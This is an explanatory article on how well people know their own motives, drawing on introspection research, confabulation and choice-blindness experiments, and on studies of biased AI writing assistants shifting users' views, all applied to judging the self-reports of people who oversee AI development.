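# How well people know their own motives, and how far to trust the overseers of AI

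## What overseers of AI report about themselves, and how a report can be wrong

In philosophy, self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, thoughts, beliefs and desires. Most philosophers since Descartes have believed that it differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), though they disagree about what the difference is. Psychologists have been more doubtful of this difference, especially when it comes to people's knowledge of why they act as they do. The disagreement matters in practice when people with authority vouch for their own motives and others must decide whether to rely on what they say, as is often the case with those who build, test and regulate artificial intelligence (AI).

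### Overseers and their decisions

An overseer is a person whose judgement helps determine how developers train, test, release or restrict an AI system. Overseers include company leaders, safety staff, board members, outside evaluators, regulators, and the raters who score a model's answers when developers use those scores to train it. A self-report is what an overseer says about their own motives, values, reasons or impartiality.

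A few people make some of the large decisions about AI. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), company staff draft a report on the risks of its Claude models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment may go ahead. The board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on how little Anthropic's models add to the risk that other developers' models already pose. The policy also commits the company to delay development under some conditions, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, and someone has to judge whether those conditions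 hold.

Overseers still have to make these judgements when they have test results. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for mandatory safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. A person would still have to judge whether the documentation was good enough.

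The more a decision depends on judgement, the more it matters whether the overseer has a stake in it. A stake is anything the overseer gains or loses by the decision, such as shares, salary, status, friendships, power or a cause. A cause counts because a person who has warned about AI for years also loses something if a model turns out to be harmless. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. The part of the policy on the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties has no matching rule for the officer. Staff can complain about the officer to a board member, though, and Anthropic may have rules on conflicts of interest elsewhere.

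Suppose a safety lead at an AI company must approve or block the release of a new model. She holds shares worth several years of her salary, and they will probably rise if the release goes ahead. The test results are ambiguous because the model failed most of the dangerous tasks, but the testers suspect it can do more than they saw. She approves the release and says that the shares did not affect her decision. Nothing so far shows that she is wrong about this, and a colleague without shares might have approved it too.

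### Four claims and the evidence for each

An overseer in her place may make four different claims about herself. They sound alike, so a listener who accepts one can easily end up accepting the rest.

In a *value claim*, an overseer reports what she cares about, such as "Preventing a catastrophe matters more to me than money." OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* opens with a public example, a "core belief" in human control. People can report their values fairly reliably. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), research psychologists have generally doubted people's knowledge of their attitudes less than their knowledge of what causes those attitudes, and there is no independent measure that philosophers would generally trust over a person's own report. Reaction-time tests of hidden attitudes have drawn criticism for giving the same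 person different scores on different days and for predicting behaviour poorly. Better evidence comes from occasions when the overseer gave something up for the value, such as when she delayed a release to her own disadvantage. But even a true value claim settles little, because a person may care about safety more than money and still interpret an ambiguous test too favourably when money is at stake.

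With a *reason claim*, the lead explains a particular choice: "I approved it because the model failed the dangerous tasks." She is claiming that this was her motive, a consideration that in fact moved the choice, whether or not she would give it as a reason. A consideration can be a good reason for the release and still have played no part in her approving it. The direct test is to change the factor and see whether the choice changes. Psychologists do this with groups, giving a piece of information to some participants and withholding it from others. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson relied on such comparisons in 1977 when they argued that people often misreport what influenced them. Nobody can rerun a single release decision this way, so the remaining evidence is indirect: notes the lead made before she decided, pass marks she fixed before the results came in, and her treatment of similar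 results in earlier releases.

Her statement about the shares is a *no-influence claim*. It implies that she would have weighed the same results in the same way without the shares. Through introspection she can at most fail to notice an influence, and that failure is evidence only if people usually notice influences of this kind. For outside evidence, a colleague without shares could judge the same file before hearing her verdict. One disagreement would prove little, since competent reviewers differ anyway, but a company could compare reviewers with and without shares over many files, ideally with the shares assigned at random. The comparison should cover how thoroughly they checked as well as their verdicts, because a stake might reduce a reviewer's checking without changing her decision.

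How strongly her denial counts as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If leads whose shares have swayed them deny it just as often as other leads do, the ratio is one and her denial is not evidence either way.

The *power claim*, "If I ran this company, I would still stop a dangerous release," is a forecast. The lead can know what she now intends, but other things will also shape her conduct in a job she has never held. Her behaviour after earlier promotions is evidence about the claim, and so is the behaviour of other people who reached such posts. She can, however, help to make the forecast true. The philosopher Victoria McGeer compares a person who describes their own mind to the driver of a car, who can say where the car is going because the driver can make it go there.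 A public promise also creates expectations that help to keep the speaker to it. But these expectations have the least force when they are most needed, because a person who gains enough power no longer has to answer to those who remember the promise.

### Lying, self-deception and ignorance

If the shares did sway the lead, her denial is false, and she may be lying, deceiving herself or unaware of their influence.

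*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something you believe is false, with the intention that they believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement is true. Similarly, if a lead suspects that money swayed her and denies it, she is lying even if her suspicion is mistaken. She could also mislead without lying. The statement "I have never sold a single share" may be true and still give a listener the wrong idea, which is a reason to word the question to her precisely.

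Self-deception, where it concerns oneself, means coming to hold a flattering or convenient belief because it is flattering or convenient. Philosophers argue over how this is possible. If it works as one person's deception of another does, the self-deceiver must know the truth and also believe the opposite, and must fall for a trick that they are knowingly playing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes several attempts to save this picture by dividing the mind into parts, or by spreading the trick over months so that the deceiver has time to forget it. Alfred Mele's account does without the intention. For Mele it is enough, roughly, that a motive biases the way a person handles the evidence, that the bias produces a false belief, and that the evidence in the person's possession points the other way. (Mele later added that the person consciously sees a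 significant chance of being wrong.)

On this account, the lead can deceive herself without a secret plan to do so. She remembers the release she held back last year, forgets the two she hurried through, and asks a friendly colleague whether she has been fair. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion the reasoner wants to reach. To explain when it happens, Mele proposes that people test a belief in a way that guards against the error that would hurt them most. The lead may lose her role in the decision and some of her standing if she wrongly concludes that she is biased, but may never notice any harm if she wrongly concludes that she is fair. José Luis Bermúdez has objected that people often want something badly without forming a biased belief about it, and that an account like Mele's must explain why. The objection also matters for anyone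 judging the lead, because her having a stake does not establish that she has deceived herself.

The lead may also be wrong through ignorance, which needs no motive. Her shares may have influenced how she read the results without her noticing, while she had no evidence against her denial and no wish to avoid any. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, distinguishes the two cases. A self-deceived person is at some level aware of information that would lead to the correct belief, whereas other people are wrong merely because they lack it. The difference shows, if at all, when new evidence arrives. An ignorant lead should change her mind when shown figures on how shareholders at her company had decided, while a self-deceived one will tend to find reasons why the figures do not apply to her, though such reasons may be good ones.

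A sincere speaker believes what she says, so sincerity rules out lying, but her belief can still be false. The self-deceived lead and the ignorant lead both believe their denials. An oath, a reputation for honesty and a steady manner under questioning are useful evidence that a lead is not lying, but they are not evidence that she was in a position to know.

### Introspection and its limits

Introspection is learning about one's own mind by attending to it, as when someone notices a flash of anger. People can also learn about their minds by inferring from their behaviour, as an observer would. For example, someone might conclude that they love Thai food because they keep driving across town to get it. The lead can attend to what she feels when she thinks about the share price, or she can look for a pattern in her past approvals. Anyone else with the same files can look for that pattern too,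 and may judge it more impartially.

Philosophers usually limit introspection to current or very recent mental states. If somebody asks the lead in December why she approved a release in June, she has to rely on memory and inference, even if answering feels like looking inward. Philosophers also generally doubt that people can introspect their own character traits, such as impartiality. Cognitive scientists treat introspective reports as data to explain and do not take them at face value. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, adds that nobody yet knows whether introspection of simple processes, such as where one's attention went during a visual search, is continuous with what social psychologists call self-knowledge. So even if people report these simple processes accurately, we can't conclude that they report their motives accurately.

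These limits relate to an old dispute about "privileged access", the idea that people know their own mental states more securely than they know other things, and by a method nobody else can use. Acquaintance theorists, following Bertrand Russell, hold that people are in direct contact with at least some of their states, pain being the clearest example. Inner-sense theorists such as David Armstrong hold that the mind scans itself much as the eye scans a room, and that it can make mistakes. Peter Carruthers and other defenders of self-interpretation think that people work out their own beliefs and desires from inner speech, feelings and circumstances, with the same faculty they use to interpret other people. Gareth Evans pointed out that someone who wants to know whether they expect a third world war thinks about world affairs, not about themselves, and "transparency" theories build on that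 remark. Rationalists such as Sydney Shoemaker argue that no rational being could be wholly blind to its own beliefs, and agentialists such as Richard Moran trace a person's authority over their beliefs and intentions to their responsibility for them. Expressivists hold that saying "I'm in pain" expresses pain much as a wince does. Gilbert Ryle thought the contrast between self-knowledge and knowledge of others was exaggerated, and that people know themselves somewhat better mainly because they are always present to observe themselves.

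Few of these theories would help the lead, because they are mostly about sensations, beliefs, desires and intentions. Hardly any of them extends the privilege to knowledge of what caused a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no major philosopher now holds that such knowledge is infallible. Evans's remark also points to a way her report could mislead. When someone asks the lead whether she believes that the model is safe, she will rightly think about the test results, and if the shares have biased her reading of those results, her answer will be a true report of a biased belief. But Wilson conceded in 2002 that people have privileged access to the cause of a response when conscious thought really does produce it. A lead who worked through a written list of criteria, and approved the model because it met them, may well be able to say so correctly.

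### The order of the checks

Someone deciding how far to rely on the lead's denial can first ask whether people can generally report the kind of fact she is reporting. If she has also given an explanation, they can then ask how much a fluent explanation shows. People sometimes confabulate, which means they give a sincere but unfounded account of their own choice or behaviour. In choice blindness experiments, participants fail to report that an outcome presented as their own choice is not the one they chose, and they often give reasons for choosing it. Some may have noticed the switch without saying so, which is called covert detection.

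The next questions are whether she has a stake, and whether stakes of that size and kind tend to change people's judgement without their noticing. Her claim to be impartial needs a separate check because of the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people. After that, one can look at the record of how often such assurances have held up, both among AI developers and in professions that have relied on them for longer, such as medicine and auditing. For whatever is still in doubt, the practical questions are what the lead could do to know her own motives better, and how her company could arrange the approval so that less of it depends on her answer.

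## Which facts about their own choices people can report

When the safety lead says that her shares did not affect her decision, she is making a claim about what caused a choice. Psychologists have disagreed for almost fifty years about how well people can identify such causes, and much of the disagreement goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and sensing, and know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. But they doubted that people can observe the process that turns information into a judgement or a choice.

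### The stocking study

They found their best-known evidence by accident, after a failed attempt to find out whether the smell of clothes affects shoppers. In what they presented as a consumer survey, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* quotes the percentages from a later report as 12, 17, 31 and 40 from left to right. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether it had played a part, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

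In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here "Tide"), from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when they explained their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

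Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer questions about why they acted or felt as they did with a plausible theory. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, they suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked only that the people he most dislikes were absent. He may well be right, but a friend who stayed at home could have given the same explanation, so his being right is not evidence that he observed the cause.

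This suggested comparing people's reports with the guesses of outside observers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read a long file on a job applicant. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file said how such facts would influence their own ratings. The researchers then correlated each set of answers with the facts' true effects. A correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

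For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the observers did about as badly. The two groups' answers were very similar on all four qualities. Nisbett and Wilson took this to mean that both groups relied on the same common theories, which happened to be right about intelligence. They proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

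### Which objections succeed

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), John Adair and Barry Spinner similarly argued that the data do not hold up once one allows for what participants think an experimenter wants. They also thought the comparison with observers was confounded. This is partly right, since one person can know by introspection what another correctly guesses, so matching answers don't show that introspection is absent. But if people do better than observers, that still counts in favour of some private knowledge.

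Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and made an unfalsifiable claim, according to the abstract on PhilArchive. The last objection is the weakest. Nisbett and Wilson could attribute any single correct report to a theory that happened to be right, but they also said that reports more accurate than observers' guesses would count against their claim.

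The statistical objection has more merit, at least for the job-applicant experiment. Nisbett and Bellows correlated group averages over only five facts. If one reader minded the spilled coffee, another didn't, and both knew this about themselves, the average would hide their self-knowledge. Researchers have to study people individually to find out whether they know how their own judgement differs from other people's.

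The objection about causality has had the most influence. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, credit Smith and Miller with the point that position probably did not directly affect the shoppers' choices. People usually look at such a row from left to right. If a shopper prefers the current pair whenever it is no worse than the previous one, she will choose the right-most of four identical pairs. She was comparing quality, so she is right to say that she chose on quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced this person.

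Their explanation is plausible, and Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something like it, but nobody has shown that it is right. Nakajima and colleagues describe mixed findings. Shoppers in California tended to take identical goods from the middle of a shelf, while shoppers in Japan favoured the right. In a mock shop, people using their right hand took 62 per cent of items from the right-most row, and those using their left took 63 per cent from the left-most. Researchers have to know the real cause of a choice before they can call someone's account of it wrong, and in the stocking study they knew only that position made a difference.

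The objection succeeds as a defence of introspection, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether an outside factor changed a decision. The arrangement of the table did change what the shoppers chose, and they denied it. Owning shares could have a similar indirect effect on a safety lead by biasing how she reads test results. She would then be right that she approved because the results looked reassuring, but wrong that the shares had no influence, even if her introspection worked perfectly.

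*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) offers a related defence. According to its abstract, sceptics have confused the process of deciding, which is a proper target of introspection, with the psychological causes of that process, and have confused introspection with reasoning and looking back. If this is right, the stocking study is not evidence that introspection is untrustworthy. But it also means that introspection is not supposed to reveal the causes of a decision, which are what a no-influence claim is about.

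In a commentary printed with Newell and Shanks, a philosopher asked why the shoppers had not simply reported their rule, if they had one. The philosopher answered that the study invited confabulation because there was no good reason to prefer any of the stockings, so any reason a shopper gave was bound to be wrong. This is a fair limit on what the study can show, since people may still know their reasons when they have some. However, the philosopher also counted hard cases, in which the reasons do not clearly favour one option, among the poor conditions for introspection, and a release decision based on ambiguous results is such a case.

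The accuracy of people's reports also depends on when and how researchers ask. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they were attending to if they are asked during the task or soon after it. Drawing partly on this work, Newell and Shanks proposed that researchers testing awareness should ask about information that was relevant to the choice, ask soon, give people the cues they need to remember, and avoid pressing them to answer in a particular way. Delay is a weak objection to the stocking study, because the interviewer asked at once, but a stronger one to studies of experts.

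In one such study from 1972, 13 stockbrokers judged stocks on eight indicators and then said how heavily they had relied on each. The correlation between their answers and the weights that researchers inferred from their judgements was only 0.34. Researchers in studies like this usually ask for the weights once, after a long series of cases. British researchers used a different test with family doctors who had made prescribing decisions about 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts, one of which showed the weights inferred from their own decisions, and picked the three that seemed most like their own. The doctors included the right chart 48 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent expected by chance, so they evidently knew something about their own judgement that a single set of ratings might not have brought out.

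Newell and Shanks also cite experiments from the 1980s in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did. So the claim that people know no more than observers about their own choices is too strong. Nisbett and Wilson's narrower finding, that people often fail to report an influence that doesn't look like a reason, holds up better.

### A hundred choices over nine attributes

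Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested people on choices they did have reasons for. They recruited 300 Americans for each of three experiments. In the first two, participants made 100 choices between pairs of hypothetical homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third, participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it.

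Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also said whether they had used any of three common shortcuts: choosing on a single attribute, treating every attribute that mattered as equally important, or noting only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much. The researchers then fitted mathematical models to each person's choices to find the weights and method that best explained them. They checked the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights they knew.

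A smaller example shows how the comparison works. Suppose a renter makes many choices between pairs of homes, each scored from 0 to 1 on four attributes, with 1 the best. The table below lists first the weights she reports afterward, then the weights that best fit her choices. Homes A and B are one of the pairs she saw.

| Attribute | Reported weight | Fitted weight | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
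| Size | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Kitchen | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Quiet street | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Light | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A home's value is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. With the reported weights, home A is worth 1.05 and home B 1.10, so she should have taken B. With the fitted weights, A is worth 0.98 and B 0.92, so she should have taken A. If she took A, that counts against her report, but only slightly, because a single choice might be a slip. A hundred choices can narrow down the weights quite well.

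The correlation between the two sets of weights measures how accurate her report is. The reported weights average 0.45 and the fitted ones 0.40. If we multiply each reported weight's distance from its average by the matching fitted weight's distance and add the four products, we get 0.24. The squared distances sum to 0.35 for the reported weights and 0.24 for the fitted ones, so the correlation is 0.24 / √(0.35 × 0.24), or about 0.83. This is high, but she still overstated how much the kitchen mattered and wrongly ranked it above the quiet street. People can report the general pattern of their choices accurately while misjudging the one attribute that a listener cares about.

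In the real experiments the average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which made an accurate report easy, but the averages without such people were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent gave a fully correct account of which shortcuts they had used, compared with one in six by chance. Only 40 per cent of participants had weighed the attributes in the full way that earlier researchers assumed everyone did, so those researchers may have found poor self-knowledge partly because they fitted the wrong model.

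Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. They showed each of about 400 new participants all the choices of one earlier participant and paid them according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights and method. The original choosers had received no such bonus but were still more accurate. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers'. This is strong evidence that people know something about their choices that an observer cannot infer from the choices alone. The observers' accuracy for homes also shows that an outsider can sometimes learn a lot from a good record of someone's choices.

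The choosers' advantage might come from what they already believed about themselves rather than from introspection. Someone who has always hated small rooms can report a heavy weight on size without observing how they made their choices in the experiment. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser. But they agree that they have not ruled it out. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested asking people for their weights before they make any choices, which would help separate the two explanations. For some purposes a correct report is useful whatever its source, but the source matters when something new enters a decision, such as a first grant of shares, because a long-standing belief about oneself will not reflect the change.

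The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes experiments to 147 decision scientists and asked them to forecast the average correlation. The mean forecast was 0.44, and senior faculty were furthest off, with a mean of 0.32. Only three of the 147 predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Their mean forecast for the share of people who would name the right method, 36 per cent, was almost exactly right. Anyone who learned from the older literature that people hardly know why they make their choices should probably trust reports of this kind more.

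Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues gave participants questionnaires about their own self-reflection and insight, along with tests of attention and reasoning, but none of these measures reliably predicted who would be accurate. Some of the variation may be noise, because each person's correlation is calculated from only nine pairs of numbers. Still, an overseer's belief that she is unusually self-aware is little reason to trust her report more.

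### How far the result carries over to overseers

The conditions of these experiments favoured accurate reports. Each attribute was named in a table, so participants did not have to work out what might have influenced them. Nothing in the table was embarrassing to care about. The researchers had also told participants to watch how they chose, one of the special measures that Nisbett and Wilson said their own studies had left out. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that influences may be harder to notice when nobody lists them, and that people may be motivated to remain ignorant of biases in their social choices.

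Some decisions about AI resemble the experiments. If the safety lead scores a model on eight written criteria and says that the results on dangerous tasks counted most, she is reporting the relative weight of listed considerations, soon after weighing them. Even Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate about this. They thought that university admissions officers and car mechanics could say roughly how they weigh the evidence, because their professions teach them explicit rules. But they worried that such people might only be reciting the rules. To check for this, a company could ask the lead which weights she used and which weights a colleague used. If her account of her own weights fits her record no better than her account of the colleague's weights fits the colleague's record, she probably has no special knowledge of her own judgement.

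The lead's shares are not among the criteria, and the renter's correlation covers only the attributes in the table. If the renter had also preferred homes owned by her friends, her reported and fitted weights for the four attributes could match perfectly even though the calculation left out this preference. An analyst who suspected it could add ownership to the table and see whether it improved the prediction of her choices. An analyst could also add each release's expected effect on the lead's shares, but the lead will have made far fewer than a hundred comparable decisions. More capable models may also both raise the share price and score worse on dangerous tasks, making the two influences hard to separate.

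Nisbett and Wilson also listed kinds of influence that people are particularly likely to miss, and several could easily affect a release decision. One is the order of information, such as when the lead reads a reassuring summary before the troubling transcripts. Another is the absence of something, such as an objection from a respected colleague. People also tend to look for causes as large as their effects, so she may not suspect that tiredness or a colleague's tone of voice contributed to an important approval.

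A listener can make an accurate report more likely. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time, which is a reason to ask the lead on the day rather than at a review six months later. The form of the question also matters. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which researchers used structured interviews to learn the rules flight instructors followed in making judgements. For 12 of the 19 instructors, the stated rules predicted their judgements better than the weights a statistical model had inferred.

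### Unnoticed influence from AI assistants

An AI assistant that helps an overseer draft a risk assessment, or summarises test results for them, may influence their decision, but this influence is usually missing from the list of criteria. Researchers can measure it by randomly assigning people to different assistants.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts and also shifted the beliefs they reported in a survey afterwards.

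Members of the same group then tested more serious subjects. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reported two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes moved towards the position the AI suggestions favoured. Most were unaware that the suggestions were biased. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the study's publication in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor explaining it to them afterwards reduced the shift, Sterling Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

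The effect also appears with chatbots and in decisions about spending. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans act as a city mayor dividing up leftover funds. They proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and submitted a final version. Democrats who talked to a chatbot with a conservative bias cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who talked to a liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. People who recognised the bias moved about as much as those who did not, but this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers did not randomly assign who would recognise it.

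People can also carry a bias into their own later judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether arrays of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer on about 33 per cent of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3 per cent of those where it agreed. The interaction made their judgements more biased. A rater who scores thousands of model outputs alongside an automated grader is in a somewhat similar position, though nobody in this experiment was an expert or had a reason to distrust the AI.

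People may accept an influence even after learning about it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI thought the writers were more opinionated and more competent when they had used it. The writers objected to many of these distortions when they learned of them, yet still preferred the AI-assisted text. The experiment was about how writers come across and does not show that their own opinions changed. But it suggests that an evaluator may sign a report even after noticing that an AI assistant has made it sound more certain than she is.

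These results give a rough idea of how much weight to give an evaluator's statement that "I didn't notice the assistant influencing me." Suppose that 60 per cent of influenced people would say this, which fits the finding that a majority were unaware, and that 95 per cent of uninfluenced people would say it too. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. Someone who had thought influence was as likely as not should now put the chance that there was none at about 61 per cent. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would leave considerable doubt. As with the shares, a company could learn more by comparing evaluators who work with and without the assistant.

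## Confabulation and choice blindness: what a fluent explanation shows

The safety lead will probably deny that her shares influenced her and explain why she approved the release. If her explanation is detailed and confident, a listener may conclude that she knows her own reasons. This conclusion is sound only if people who don't know their reasons rarely give such explanations.

### Split-brain patients

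Some of the best-known cases of confabulation come from people whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. After this, a picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, which in most people cannot produce speech. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. He said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced this explanation, had received no information about the snow.

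Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere works as an "interpreter" that constructs plausible stories about why the person acted. The case shows that someone can explain an action promptly and sincerely without any access to its cause, but not how often healthy people do so. If the man's brain had been intact, the information about the snow would have reached the areas that produce speech, and he might have said that shovels are for snow.

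Brain scans of healthy people support the comparison only in part. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, scanned 57 people while they silently explained their choices, including some they had not made. The false explanations came with more activity in regions used to think about other people's minds, which fits the view that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others. But the extra activity was all on the right side of the brain, which is hard to reconcile with an interpreter on the left. Vogel found no region that was more active during true explanations, though one scanning study could easily miss such a region.

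### Switching the photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to obtain false explanations from healthy people. They told 120 participants that the study was about facial attractiveness. In each of 15 rounds, the experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. In three of these rounds, it was the photograph the participant had not chosen. The experimenter had hidden a copy of it behind the chosen photograph, and he slid the copy forward while his sleeve covered the chosen one.

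The researchers excluded two participants who saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 reported 46 of the 354 switches at the time, or 13 per cent. Some had only two seconds to look at the faces, but people with unlimited time and dissimilar faces still reported no more than 27 per cent. In an interview afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, and anyone who said they had noticed something had a chance to pick out the switched photographs. Including these late reports, participants caught at most 26 per cent of all switches. When the researchers described such an experiment to participants who had missed every switch, 84 per cent believed they would have spotted one.

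Explanations given after a switch were about as long as the others, and raters who did not know which were which judged them equally specific, emotional and certain. A few could only have been about the new face. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. Others still fitted the original choice, such as a remark about a woman's smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn.

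Suppose the lead defends a decision without objecting that it wasn't hers. People nearly always accept choices they made. If they also accept 87 per cent of choices they did not make, as these participants did, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.87, or about 1.15. Her defence would then raise the probability that the decision was hers from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent.

However, a participant can notice a switch simply by remembering which face they pointed to, as Vogel observes. Noticing it therefore doesn't show that they know their motives, and someone who misses it may still have known at the time why they preferred the original. The explanation they give afterwards is what bears on motives. The results show that detail and confidence are poor guides to whether an explanation is true. Most explanations could still be true, though, and people's accuracy about why they preferred one home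 to another suggests that many are. The results therefore don't require the "radical reading" that Johansson and colleagues mentioned, on which confabulation is the norm and truthful explanation is what needs arguing for.

### Moral and political opinions

Choosing between strangers' faces is a trivial decision, so researchers have tried the procedure in many other settings. Vogel counts at least 60 studies that found the effect. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a thesis from Lund University, describes an experiment in which supermarket shoppers compared two jams or two teas. The researchers secretly switched the contents, then had the shoppers sample their favourite again. The shoppers caught no more than a third of the switches.

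In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) surveyed people on paper about moral principles and controversies then in the news. They used a magic trick to reverse two of each participant's answers, then discussed the answers with the participant. Most reversals went undetected, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just stated. They reported that 69 per cent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, but this figure overstates the effect because it includes people who caught the other one.

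In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people during a close Swedish election how they intended to vote and had them fill in a survey on issues that divided the two coalitions. They secretly altered the answers to make each person appear to belong to the opposite camp, asked them to explain the altered answers, added up the score and asked again how they would vote. Participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers.

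Some people's opinions changed afterwards. Voting intentions shifted in the Swedish study, and Vogel found that people who missed a switch of faces were more likely to choose the falsely attributed face when they saw the pair again. In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback on a survey made Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least momentarily. But Rieznik and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions using a similar procedure in Argentina. Their participants were also less confident about altered answers they had failed to report, which suggests they retained some information about the original answer. The evidence for a lasting change of political opinion is therefore weaker than the evidence that people will defend an altered answer on the spot.

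### Noticing without saying so

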